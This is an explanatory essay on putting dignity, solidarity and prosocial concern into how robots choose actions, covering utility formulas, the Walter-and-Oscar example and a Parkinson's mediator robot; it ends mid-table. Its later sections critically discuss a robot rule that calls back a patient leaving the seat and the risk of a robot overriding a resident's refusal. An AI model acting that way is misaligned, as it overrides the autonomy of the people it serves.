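# Encoding dignity, solidarity and other social values in how robots choose actions

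## How robots choose actions, and which social values are at stake

A robot that works near people constantly has to choose what to do, such as which object to pick up, which way to drive or whether to wait. Its program usually chooses by comparing numbers, which mostly stand for time, energy, distance or success at the task. It either takes the action with the best estimated balance of benefits and drawbacks, or searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal efficiently. Many researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work and live together, think the choice should also take account of values such as the dignity of a co-worker, the solidarity of a team and the interests of bystanders. A program can do this only if someone first puts those values into a form it can process, such as a quantity, a rule, a ranking or a collection of examples. This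 is an engineering problem, but it also raises the philosophical question of whether the resulting numbers mean anything.

### Plans and their costs

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. A state is a description of how things stand, made up of facts that may be true or false, such as "ball 7 is on the grass" or "the robot is at the bin". *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) sets out a standard definition, in which a planning task consists of a set of such facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal (the facts that must hold at the end). Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. To pick up ball 7, for instance, the robot must be next to the ball with an empty gripper; afterwards the ball is in the gripper and no longer on the grass. The planner strings actions together so that each one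 leaves the world in a state where the next is possible. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions:

cost(plan) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

A plan is optimal if no other plan that reaches the goal costs less.

The designer chooses what the cost measures. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) it is the number of actions, so the optimal plan is the shortest one, but it could also be time or battery charge. Many planners guarantee only that the plan reaches the goal. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls these planners "satisficing" and distinguishes them from the less common kind that also guarantees the best plan. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) gives each plan a second number besides cost, its disruption, which measures how much the plan disturbs the starting state. For example, a plan to reach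 one cup by sweeping everything else off the table may have a low cost but high disruption.

A consideration that appears in neither the facts nor the costs cannot affect the search. If no fact records whether a co-worker minds what the robot does, the planner cannot distinguish a plan that upsets the co-worker from one that does not.

### Uncertain outcomes and long runs

The planner described so far assumes that every action has one known result. Where results are uncertain, the usual standard is expected utility. Utility is a number saying how good or bad an outcome or action is for the purpose of choosing. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given that action, and adds the products:

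EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

Suppose a robot has to carry a load to a bin and only time matters, so the utility of an outcome is minus the number of minutes it takes. The long route always takes four minutes. The short route goes through a gate, which is open with probability 0.7. The trip takes two minutes if the gate is open and seven if it is shut, because the robot then has to turn back.

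EU(short way) = 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−7) = −3.5

EU(long way) = −4

The robot takes the short way. It would do so whenever the probability of an open gate exceeded 0.6.

Now suppose that a seven-minute trip makes the robot late for its next job, so the designer gives that outcome a utility of −10 instead of −7. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but the short way now has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−10) = −4.4, and the robot goes the long way round. The designer therefore has to get the distances between the utilities right, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes identically lead to opposite advice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, as when converting minutes to seconds, changes no decision, and neither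 does adding the same amount to all of them, but other changes may.

Theorists have defined utility differently. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the classic utilitarians, meant pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today mean preference, which need not be selfish. For example, a person may prefer to give money to charity rather than spend it on dinner. When roboticists call a method "utilitarian", they often mean only that it picks the action with the highest net utility, however the designer defines utility.

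A working robot makes many choices in a row, and each one affects what it can do later. Engineers model this with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely an action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards (numbers that score each step). The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so if it matters that a robot has already corrected the same colleague twice this morning, the state has to include that. Rewards serve the purpose here that costs serve in planning, though *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* points out that in planning, reaching the goal is most commonly the only reward.

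The robot's aim is to collect the highest expected total of rewards over time, and designers usually make later rewards count for less. They do this with a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps ahead for 81 per cent. A robot might be able to spend five minutes cleaning its gripper to save two minutes on each of its next three jobs. Without discounting, it cleans the gripper, because it gives up five minutes to save six. If each job is one step and γ is 0.9, the saving counts for 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 4.9 minutes, so the robot leaves the gripper dirty. The discount factor is a free parameter, a number that the designer may choose or adjust to fit the data. This choice matters a good deal for social values. Trust between co-workers,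 for example, can take weeks to build, and a robot that discounts heavily will seldom give up time today to build it.

### Efficiency, solidarity and prosocial concern

Designers already build some regard for people into robots. A warehouse delivery robot, for example, stops when an obstacle appears in front of it. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2014), Scheutz uses the philosopher James Moor's term "implicit ethical agents" for such machines, because their designers have built in precautions for the situations they foresaw. The precautions can fail in other situations. In one of Scheutz's imagined cases, a worker is about to dash past the delivery robot when it senses someone close by and stops abruptly, and the worker runs into it. The robot has no record that it hurt anyone, so it cannot learn from the collision. Scheutz argues that a robot's utility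 function will probably not reflect how serious a moral wrong is unless someone has put moral value into the calculation.

In *Relational Enhancement*, Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) tried to identify what is missing when a robot works alongside people for months rather than minutes. They proposed judging a human-robot team by three components.

Efficiency is how productively the team does a task with the time, labour and materials available. Planners and utility calculations already serve it well.

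Solidarity is the extent to which team members share goals and consider one another's interests and abilities. It includes trust and team rapport, which is the mutual attention, good feeling and coordination between people working together. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, looking after an injured team member lowers output for now, but the team may gain more than it lost when the person recovers and returns with greater loyalty and drive. A team can also lose solidarity without any immediate effect on its results, so a supervisor who looks only at task scores may notice too late.

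Prosocial concern is a team's regard for people outside it whom its work affects. For example, suppose a human and a robot have given an injured woman first aid and must move her into a vehicle to get her to hospital. She yelps in pain and starts to cry, and her family and neighbours insist that the team stop. How the team treats her and the people around her will affect whether it succeeds and whether the neighbourhood cooperates next time.

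The three components can support one another, but they can also conflict, and these conflicts make the framework interesting. Wilson and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. They argue for the framework and work through one example at length, but they do not report an experiment.

### Walter and Oscar

White and orange balls lie all over a football field, and each colour has its own bin. Walter has to collect the white balls and Oscar the orange ones. They must finish by a fixed time because another team has booked the field. Walter is quicker and, after putting away the last white ball, notices an orange ball nearby. Oscar is still busy at the other end of the field.

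Wilson and colleagues first tell the story about two human workers. They think one would normally expect Walter to help. No rule forbids it, he has nothing else to do, and some people would find it rude to stand and watch. There seems to be an implied social contract. Then they change one detail, making Walter a fast, efficient ball-scooping robot, and it is no longer obvious that the same contract applies.

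If only time counts, the problem is easy. Each orange ball Walter collects saves Oscar a walk, so a planner that minimises finishing time will send the robot to the nearest orange ball. The one complication is whether Walter knows that orange balls go in the orange bin, since it has so far handled only white ones.

Solidarity gives reasons both for and against Walter helping Oscar. By sorting the orange balls correctly, Walter might show Oscar that it is reliable. But Oscar might place more trust in a robot that only does what it has been told to do. Oscar has also been doing his share of the work, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that having Walter finish it unasked could devalue his contribution and leave him feeling slow, incompetent or even useless.

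People outside the team also complicate the choice. If the next team arrives to find balls on the grass, it loses time it had booked, and Walter's help may be the only way to prevent that. But people watching might feel that a robot should not step into a human's job in this way. Wilson and colleagues identify four competing priorities: finishing as efficiently as possible, staying out of the way of the other teams and their spectators, preserving the dignity of the team's own members, and keeping those members in a good mood. Which matters most will vary from one afternoon to the next. Walter also has options between helping and doing nothing, such as asking Oscar first.

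Oscar is invented, but there is some evidence that real workers find unrequested help from an AI threatening. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that they had received it without asking. The helper was either a colleague or ChatGPT. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". On this measure of threat, unrequested help from the AI scored 2.70 and requested help 2.37, a small effect. For a human colleague, the scores were 2.83 and 1.83. The difference between 2.70 and 2.83 was not statistically significant, so the results give no reason to think that unrequested help is more threatening from an AI than from a colleague. In a second experiment with 571 workers, an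 AI that offered help and waited for an answer was about as threatening as one that helped without waiting.

Those workers were imagining an office assistant, but Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (2019), put 60 people next to a real robot arm. Person and robot each counted the letter G in strings of random characters and moved a block to the matching bin, for ten rounds of two minutes, and the experimenters varied the robot's speed. The faster the robot went, the less confident people were in their own ability. Their confidence was roughly 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale with the fastest robot than with the slowest, and the gap hardly shrank when the researchers accounted for how well each person had done. People also liked the faster robot less and got about 8 per cent less done themselves.

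This was a contest for money, and Walter and Oscar are on the same side, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the robot arm had its effect just by being fast, without helping anyone or taking over anyone's work. If the same holds on the football field, Walter's speed will have already hurt Oscar's confidence somewhat by the time Walter finishes the white balls and chooses whether to help. A designer who wants to protect Oscar's confidence would have to consider Walter's speed as well. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, found something similar with 50 people who watched videos of a team meeting that included an AI. Participants generally rated ownership of the work, its meaningfulness and job satisfaction higher when the AI was less competent or took less initiative.

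### Two senses of dignity and two of solidarity

"Dignity" can mean the equal worth of every human being or a person's felt sense of being respected, and writers on robots often use the word for both. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers about robots in healthcare, education and the home, discussed the results with six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology, and arrived at eight values. One is dignity, which covers both the respect owed to all humans and a person's self-image. Abbo and colleagues include deception under dignity, as when a robot pretends to have emotions, and also "degradation", as when an elderly person feels humiliated because a robot and not a human carer helps with personal tasks. They add that feelings of degradation vary across cultures.

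The two senses do not always coincide. Someone whom a robot deceives may be happy about it, yet the designers have failed to treat that person as an equal. Someone else may feel slighted by help that was considerate in every way. In the football example, mainly the felt kind is at risk. Oscar's worth as a human being does not depend on how fast he picks up balls, and nothing Walter does with the orange balls can lower it. But Walter's action may affect Oscar's sense of being a competent and respected worker.

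The difference between felt respect and equal worth affects how dignity can be encoded. Felt respect comes in degrees and has causes, so a robot could, at least in principle, treat it as an outcome with a probability and a utility. Equal worth does not vary, and in the tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, it cannot be traded for anything else. This suggests a limit on how a robot may treat people more than a quantity to maximise.

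"Solidarity" needs similar care. In politics, it is the ideal of standing by one another against hardship or injustice, often at some personal sacrifice, as when workers in one factory strike in support of workers in another. Wilson and colleagues use the word for a property that teams have to varying degrees, whether or not their cause is just, so even a crew of burglars could have a high degree of solidarity. The team sense is the relevant one for Walter and Oscar. A robot that increases a team's solidarity does not thereby advance labour rights, and it could conceivably keep the team cheerful and cooperative when its members would do better to complain.

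Even within a team, a robot should sometimes put other aims ahead of good feeling. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2017) describes a robot attendant in a centre for older people. One resident has grown fond of talking to it, and staff have seen the resident's mood improve. The resident has also been eating sugary food that doctors and family have asked the centre to keep away, and one evening wants to tell the robot something about their health in confidence. The staff rely on the robot to report signs of physical distress. Arnold and Scheutz think it may be better for the robot to state the limits of its confidentiality, and perhaps disappoint the resident, than to protect a bond that is partly imaginary. In their view, rapport matters because of the interests it serves, and a robot built to maximise rapport would sometimes act against those interests.

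### What else should count

A designer can include Oscar's feelings, the trust between him and Walter, or the next team's booking in an expected utility calculation, because the formula works with whatever outcomes and utilities it is given. But self-respect, unlike time, has no common unit of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the puzzle of whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's. There may be no good answer, yet anyone who assigns utilities to both lives has to give one. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on rivals to expected utility theory, counts incommensurable goods, those with no common measure, among four major challenges to the claim that the theory describes all rational preferences. As the gate example showed, putting the outcomes in the right order is not enough, because the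 sizes of the utilities can decide the action.

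## Detecting threats to dignity and rapport

A utility for Oscar's self-respect would help Walter only if the robot could estimate how its actions affect Oscar's self-respect. No sensor can measure self-respect or humiliation directly, so the robot's designer needs a proxy, a stand-in that the robot can measure with its microphones, cameras or perhaps a heart-rate monitor. One of the most detailed attempts to find proxies for dignity came from a project at Georgia Tech and Tufts University on robots that sit in on conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

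### Why a masked face misleads

Parkinson's disease gradually takes away control of movement, including small facial movements. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014) describe the resulting "facial masking" in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*. The person's lips hardly move and their stare is unbroken, so other people, including health professionals, wrongly take them to be cold, apathetic or incompetent. Patients can report accurately how they feel, but listeners often ignore their words because the face does not match them. Even a happy patient's smile can look deceptive if the muscles around the eyes stay still.

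A practitioner who wrongly thinks a patient is withdrawn may also ask mainly about problems, which can draw less engaged answers that seem to confirm the misjudgement. Arkin and colleagues cite a study in which people with Parkinson's gave more positive and engaged answers when asked what had been satisfying about the past week than when asked what had been difficult.

The idea behind the project was that a robot could notice when such a conversation was going wrong and help put it right. Arkin and colleagues took dignity to include autonomy, privacy, self-respect, and freedom from strong or continued pain. Detecting threats to all of these would be a very large task, so the first model concentrated on shame.

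### Shame minus empathy

In *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2015) assume that shame does not fade by itself during a conversation. The caregiver has to relieve it by showing the patient that he or she is understood and valued. The patient's felt dignity is therefore at risk when their shame exceeds the empathy the caregiver expresses.

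They divide shame into five components. Three are external, meaning that other people make the person feel flawed, and two are internal. For each component, they propose counting certain words in the patient's speech, checking other signals, or both.

| Component of shame | Typical words | Other proposed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling out of place (external) | "nervous", "tense" | Time spent looking away; bodily signs of fear |
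| Lack of acceptance (external) | "alienated", "deserted" | Tremor worse than just before the conversation; no empathy in reply to shame |
| Direct stigmatisation (external) | | Bodily signs of anger; a strongly negative word from the caregiver about the patient |
| Seeing oneself as flawed (internal) | "worthless", "helpless" | Bodily signs of sadness |
| Having the flaw confirmed (internal) | "mortified", "muddled" | Bodily signs of frustration; failure at a question or task |

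The bodily signs are heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating.

Empathy has two components, connecting with the patient and restoring the patient's sense of self. For connection, a stock phrase such as "How sad" scores low and naming the patient's emotion ("You seem upset") scores high. For restoring the sense of self, a compassionate manner scores low and praise that separates the person from the disease scores high. A program would judge compassion from the caregiver's face, voice, gaze and posture. In this account, empathy requires both prosocial motivation (a readiness to act out of concern for the patient) and an understanding of what the patient needs.

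To turn the components into a single number, Pettinati and Arkin borrow a formula from research on guilt. The psychologists Smits and De Boeck had modelled the probability P that a person feels guilty in a given situation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + τ − θ)

Each g is the guilt-inducing power of one component of the situation: breaking a norm, worrying about it, and wanting to make amends. Each w is that component's weight, τ is a constant, θ is the person's threshold for guilt, and a scales the result. Arkin's laboratory had already adapted this formula for a military robot whose "guilt" restricted its use of weapons. In doing so it dropped the logarithm on the left and treated the right-hand side as the amount of guilt. Pettinati and Arkin propose a similar sum for shame:

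shame = a × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅ + τ − θ)

Empathy has a separate sum. Whenever the patient expresses shame and the caregiver has a chance to respond, the robot calculates both sums and adds the difference between them to a running total. If the total goes outside a set range, the robot uses posture and movement to draw the caregiver's attention to the patient without interrupting.

An invented example shows how changing one weight can reverse the robot's reason for stepping in. Suppose that in one exchange the patient scores 2 for feeling out of place and 4 for having a flaw confirmed. With every weight at 1, a threshold of 2, no constant and no scaling, shame is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. The caregiver scores 2 for connection and 1 for restoring the self, so empathy is 3 if the caregiver's threshold is zero. The running total rises by 4 − 3 = 1. If the permitted range is from −3 to 3, the robot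 steps in at the fourth exchange of this kind. If the designer doubles the weight on connection, the same exchanges each give an empathy of 5 and lower the total by 1. The robot again steps in at the fourth exchange, but now because the caregiver is showing too much empathy.

Pettinati and Arkin left the weights, thresholds, constants and bounds to later studies, and suggested that experts could set some of them using short personality questionnaires. Better data could improve these numbers, but fitting the weights would not test some of the formula's assumptions. Smits and De Boeck modeled how likely people are to feel guilty, which may differ from how strongly they feel it. Subtracting empathy from shame assumes that both can be measured in the same unit, although they belong to different people. And because the total carries over, a caregiver's earlier warmth can offset a later insult.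 If the total stands at −3 after a very warm start, an insult that produces 5 units of shame and no empathy raises it only to 2, which is too low to make the robot act.

The sensors may also misread people with Parkinson's. Pettinati and Arkin acknowledge that the research linking bodily signals to fear, sadness and anger used healthy people, whereas Parkinson's often disturbs the control of heart rate and sweating. Looking away is taken as a sign of wanting to withdraw, but an unbroken stare is a feature of a masked face. The word categories come from Suzanne Retzinger's research on married couples' quarrels, and someone discussing symptoms with a nurse may say "helpless" for different reasons.

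Even a perfect measure of shame would miss some slights. A patient who has grown used to caregivers talking over him may no longer feel ashamed when they do it. The model would then detect little to correct, though most people would say the caregivers were treating him badly.

### Six rules for stepping in

The project's second component used six if-then rules instead of trying to measure emotions. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) based these rules on behaviour that a microphone, a seat sensor or a medical record could reveal. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's web page about the project, this component was meant for more extreme situations. The governor is based on one that forbade a military robot to fire in breach of humanitarian law, but this version makes the robot act when a rule is broken.

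| Rule | What triggers it | What the designer must set | A scripted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice is well above its average for the first few minutes | How many decibels above, and for how long | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | The patient swears | How many times | As for yelling |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | Which remarks to exempt | As for yelling |
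| Silence | The microphone picks up no speech from the patient | What counts as silence, and for how long | "You are not speaking a lot today." |
| Leaving the seat | The seat sensor no longer registers the patient | How long the absence may last | "The session is not yet finished!" |
| Safety | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or caregiver | The list of risks | "I think it's not safe." |

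If the patient breaks several rules at once, the robot follows an order of priority set by an expert, with safety first. It chooses at random among rules of equal rank and among suitable remarks. It also keeps a short record of what it has tried so that it does not repeat a remark that failed.

These rules are much easier to inspect than a shame score, because anyone can see why the robot spoke. A clinic that dislikes a rule can also switch it off. Measuring loudness against the patient's own average is sensible, because people differ in how loudly they talk. Shim and Arkin gave no values for the thresholds, which they planned to set empirically. But experiments can only show how often a threshold detects what its designers want to detect, so someone still has to decide how long a patient may be silent before the silence counts as a problem.

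The choice of behaviours is harder to defend. Five of the six rules concern only the patient, and the sixth is about physical danger. A caregiver who shouts at the patient, insults him or finishes all his sentences breaks none of them. Yet Shim and Arkin say the governor is there to protect the dignity of both people, and the project began with the problem of caregivers misjudging patients.

Symptoms of Parkinson's may also trigger some of the rules. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020), a review of robots that support contact between people, points out that people with Parkinson's often speak slowly and have trouble finding words, which makes it hard for them to get into a conversation. Such a patient may be silent for long stretches, or may have to talk over someone to speak at all. The robot could respond to the silence by asking what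 is wrong, and to the interruption by telling the patient to calm down.

Shim and Arkin took the three anger rules largely from a manual on intensive outpatient treatment for substance abuse, which advises staff to tell angry clients which behaviours are not allowed and what will happen if they continue. An occupational therapist with expertise in Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that the interventions must not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules before publication, and the replies in the table are from the revised version.

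### What nine older people thought

Shim, Arkin and Pettinati built a working version and published it in 2017. According to Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, the robot could detect how loudly the patient was speaking, when the patient stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked the patient to take a medicine. Its four scenarios were yelling, silence, leaving the room and safety. In the safety scenario, it might warn the adviser that the patient had reacted badly to a medicine before. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots at the time, including this one, and judged all five far from practical use.

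The researchers filmed actors playing the four scenarios with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They showed the videos to nine older people and asked each of them the same open questions. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report that the participants thought the safety intervention was the most appropriate and essential. The participants disliked the other three, in which the robot seemed to them judgemental, commanding and critical of the patient. They would have preferred the robot to alert the caregiver discreetly and let the caregiver deal with the problem.

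A news report by Torres (2017), *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, adds that participants wondered whether both parties would have consented to a robot mediator. One said that if the robot told them to "please calm down", they would "smack him". Torres also describes how the yelling rule might apply when a patient who cannot open a pill bottle raises his voice in frustration. The robot suggests calming down a little. The microphone has measured the loudness correctly, but the patient needs help with the bottle.

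The study's nine participants were recruited for being over 60, not for having Parkinson's, and they watched actors, so their responses cannot establish how patients would react over months of real appointments. Still, their complaint matches the therapist's earlier warning about blame, and it exposes a gap in the design, because none of the governor's six rules covered the robot's own behaviour. An intervention meant to protect the patient's dignity could humiliate the patient in front of the caregiver.

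A robot can sometimes improve a patient's standing by choosing its words well, without having to detect shame or anything else in the patient. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe an experiment they ran with Akerman, in which people read about a robot summarising a patient's progress for a health-care provider. In one version the robot stressed how far the patient had complied with the treatment plan, and in the other it stressed the patient's choices and difficulties. Readers of the second version thought the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined.

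### Predicting offence before speaking

Linguists have a formula that could help a robot check its own remarks. In *Politeness* (1987), Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson analysed how speakers protect one another's "face", by which they meant a person's public self-image. Face includes the wish for approval and the wish to be free from interference. Telling someone to calm down threatens both. Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of such a threat as a sum:

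W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is considered in their culture. The greater W is, the more the speaker should soften the remark, for example by apologising or hinting. If W is great enough, the speaker should say nothing.

Suppose each term runs from 1 to 5. When a nurse who has known a patient for years tells them to calm down, D might be 1, P 2 and R 3, for a total of 6. When an unfamiliar robot says the same words, R stays at 3, but D might be 5 and P 4, because the patient can have the robot removed, for a total of 12. By the formula, the robot should therefore have used much gentler wording or said nothing, which is roughly what the nine participants wanted.

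Walker, Cahn and Whittaker, in *Improvising Linguistic Style* (1997), used the formula to choose how politely an animated character should phrase a request. Miller, Wu and Funk, in *A Computational Approach to Etiquette* (2008), also scored the politeness of what a speaker had said and compared it with the threat. Too little politeness for the threat comes across as rude, and too much as odd or insincere. This method closely resembles Pettinati and Arkin's comparison of empathy with shame, but it doesn't require measuring an emotion.

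That makes the formula practical, but it also means that the formula predicts offence without detecting it. If a mild remark hurts a patient, W does not change. Simple addition is another weakness. A large favour between close friends (1 + 1 + 5) gets the same score as a trivial request to a distant superior (3 + 3 + 1), and there is little reason to expect the two to feel alike. Brown and Levinson offered the sum as a simplification to explain patterns in how people talk. A robot that acts on it needs numbers for distance, power and imposition, and these vary across cultures.

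### From broken rules to strained relationships

The next version of the mediator treated both people as possible sources of trouble. Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, drew on transformative mediation, a practice in which the mediator tries to help each side speak clearly and acknowledge the other, without pushing for an agreement. They defined six problems that a relationship can have:

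- the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive
- the patient withdraws or pushes the caregiver away
- the caregiver sends conflicting signals of warmth, or suppresses them
- the patient does the same with negative feelings
- the patient does not respond to the caregiver's warmth
- the caregiver does not respond to the patient's distress

The program uses sensor readings from the latest part of the conversation to mark each problem as present or absent. It then picks the behaviour that addresses the highest-priority problem present. The behaviour might be encouraging the caregiver's empathy or lifting the patient's spirits. Each behaviour can take several forms, and the program chooses one at random, with odds that it adjusts after each intervention. The program no longer keeps a running total, so early warmth no longer offsets a later insult. Instead, the designer has to rank the problems and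 set a cut-off for each.

Pettinati and Arkin (2019), in *Identifying Opportunities for Relationship-Focused Robotic Interventions in Strained Hierarchical Relationships*, tested how well a program could detect two of the problems, the caregiver's insensitivity and the patient's negativity. Students stood in for patients and caregivers. Each had 15 minutes to prepare an argument about guns on campus with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and always took the opposite side. The analysis covered 28 students, half in the senior role and half in the junior one. A robot sat nearby and made small movements unrelated to the discussion. Two people labelled the videos, and the researchers tested whether the program could reproduce the labels on which both agreed, using the loudness, speed and fragmentation of each student's speech and the direction of the student's head.

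When the program reported negativity, it was right 42 per cent of the time, and it found 38.5 per cent of the negative passages. For insensitivity, it was right 51.6 per cent of the time but found only 21.1 per cent of the cases. Some students spoke loudly and fast because they were excited, and others rejected their partner's views in a flat voice. The microphone sometimes picked up the partner as well. The program did better at judging whole conversations. In the only conversation where human raters found no negativity, the program found none either.

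These were young people with mobile faces and ordinary voices, so patients with Parkinson's would probably be harder to read. A mediator that relied on this program would miss about four out of five insensitive moments, and about half of its warnings would be false. Pettinati and Arkin concluded that a robot's early interventions should simply encourage people to talk and listen, without assuming anything about how anyone feels.

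The human labels are also open to question. The two raters reached only moderate agreement. They judged that the average student showed weakness, meaning a lack of confidence or control, in 40 to 49 per cent of the passages, depending on the role. Yet the students reported that they could express themselves and had gained some understanding of the other person, with average scores between 4 and 5 out of 5. The students may have been polite on the questionnaire, or the raters may have seen distress where there was only disagreement. If what matters is whether people feel respected, the students' own reports are at least as good a standard as the raters' labels, because even a program that matched the raters perfectly would measure only how people appear to others.

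Proxies for team rapport are easier to observe, because part of rapport is visible coordination. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz review several robots that measure how much each member of a group speaks. In one study, a robot asked questions of whoever had said least during a storytelling task. People talked more, and the group's sense of cohesion rose slightly, though the result was only marginally significant. In another, a robotic microphone turned towards the quietest person. Listeners then shared small acknowledgements more evenly, and groups where this happened were better at solving a problem.

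But equal participation does not always build rapport. When Short and Matarić had a robot suggest goals to teams, the teams were more cohesive if the suggestions aimed to improve the team's performance than if they gave the weakest member more to do. The researchers had expected the opposite. Oscar might likewise prefer finishing on time to having Walter slow down for him.

### What residents and care staff want

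For all these proxies, researchers first decided what to look for. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) instead interviewed 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room. For each of the robot's tasks, participants chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards. Their answers to open questions brought the number of values to 22.

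The cards included respect, autonomy and privacy but not dignity, which did not make the final list either. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well down the list. Yet when the interviewers asked what the robot should do if a resident refused to go to therapy, every group said that the resident's decision should prevail, though most non-residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. A designer who weighted values by number of mentions would have given autonomy a low weight, and might have built a robot that overrides a resident's refusal.

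Participants also disagreed about what respect requires. One resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. Residents connected respect with having their decisions accepted, but two relatives thought a respectful robot should also show some authority. Caregivers put safety before autonomy when a confused resident wanted to walk back alone. These are the views of a few people at one home, but they show that a single threshold for "disrespect" would be wrong for some residents, even within the same home.

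A paper in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) suggests a proxy that allows for such differences: a robot should protect a person's autonomy, and thereby dignity, by matching its help to the person's need. Too much help takes over what someone could have done alone, and too little leaves the person stuck. Need is often easier to observe than shame, and the robot would help the frustrated patient open the pill bottle. But this model covers only one aspect of dignity. A person may need help and still not want it from a robot, or may want it from a robot because it is not a person. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a comparative study of caregivers' views, participants associated robots that help patients move or get into bed with dignified care, partly because patients would feel less exposed in front of others. They worried more about the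 physical risks.

Observing people to detect threats to their dignity can itself threaten it. Pettinati and Arkin's 2015 design calls for gaze tracking, bodily sensors and continuous analysis of both people's speech, yet Arkin and colleagues had counted privacy as part of dignity. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about how filming would affect an older person's dignity and wanted it to stop on request, while caregivers considered filming a necessary part of their duty. The researchers responded by having the robot analyse joint positions without storing the camera footage. A robot mediator could make similar compromises, but with less data it would probably miss more threats.

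### The patient who leaves the seat

The conflict between protecting dignity and offending it is sharpest in Shim and Arkin's fifth rule, which obliges the patient to stay until the session ends. They argue that a patient who gets up may be avoiding something difficult, and that the robot can help the patient re-engage. That is sometimes true, and a caregiver who misreads a masked face might not realise the patient is upset until the patient has left. The robot also only asks the patient to stay and does not physically prevent them from leaving.

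The seat sensor cannot distinguish distress from stiffness, a need for the toilet or a considered decision to go home. Under the rule, all of them count as violations once the time limit has passed. The rule places no matching duty on the caregiver, who may leave at will. Adults with early-stage Parkinson's are usually capable of deciding whether to continue a conversation, and autonomy is the first item in the project's own account of dignity. In the nursing-home interviews, even the people who wanted the robot to encourage residents accepted that a refusal was final. How much encouragement is right is open to debate. Winfield and colleagues note that when five ethicists assessed another program's decisions, they disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind.

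The rule protects the session more than the patient's dignity, and calling the patient back in front of the caregiver may well offend that dignity. The sensor could still be useful if the robot instead quietly told the caregiver that the patient had got up, as the nine interviewees suggested for other problems. The caregiver could then ask why, and the patient would remain free to leave.

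## Adding social values into one utility function

Even if Walter could reliably estimate how each option would affect Oscar's sense of being respected, it would still have to weigh that effect against the time saved and the interests of the team that has booked the field. The usual method is to score each option on each value, multiply each score by that value's weight and add up the results.

### Walter's three options

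For Walter, the sum might look like this:

U(a) = wE·E(a) + wD·D(a) + wP·P(a)

Here a is an action, and E(a), D(a) and P(a) are its scores for efficiency, Oscar's felt dignity and prosocial concern. On the football field, prosocial concern mostly means regard for the next team. Each weight w sets how much one value counts relative to the others, and the three weights add up to 1.

Giving Oscar's feelings their own term in the utility function is unusual. Kuipers (2016) writes in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* that utility in AI typically means the agent's own expected reward. Researchers could instead define it as the welfare of everyone in society, but that is much harder to implement and they seldom seriously propose it.

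The scores and weights in this table are only an illustration.

| Option | E | D | P | U with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | U with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help unasked | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
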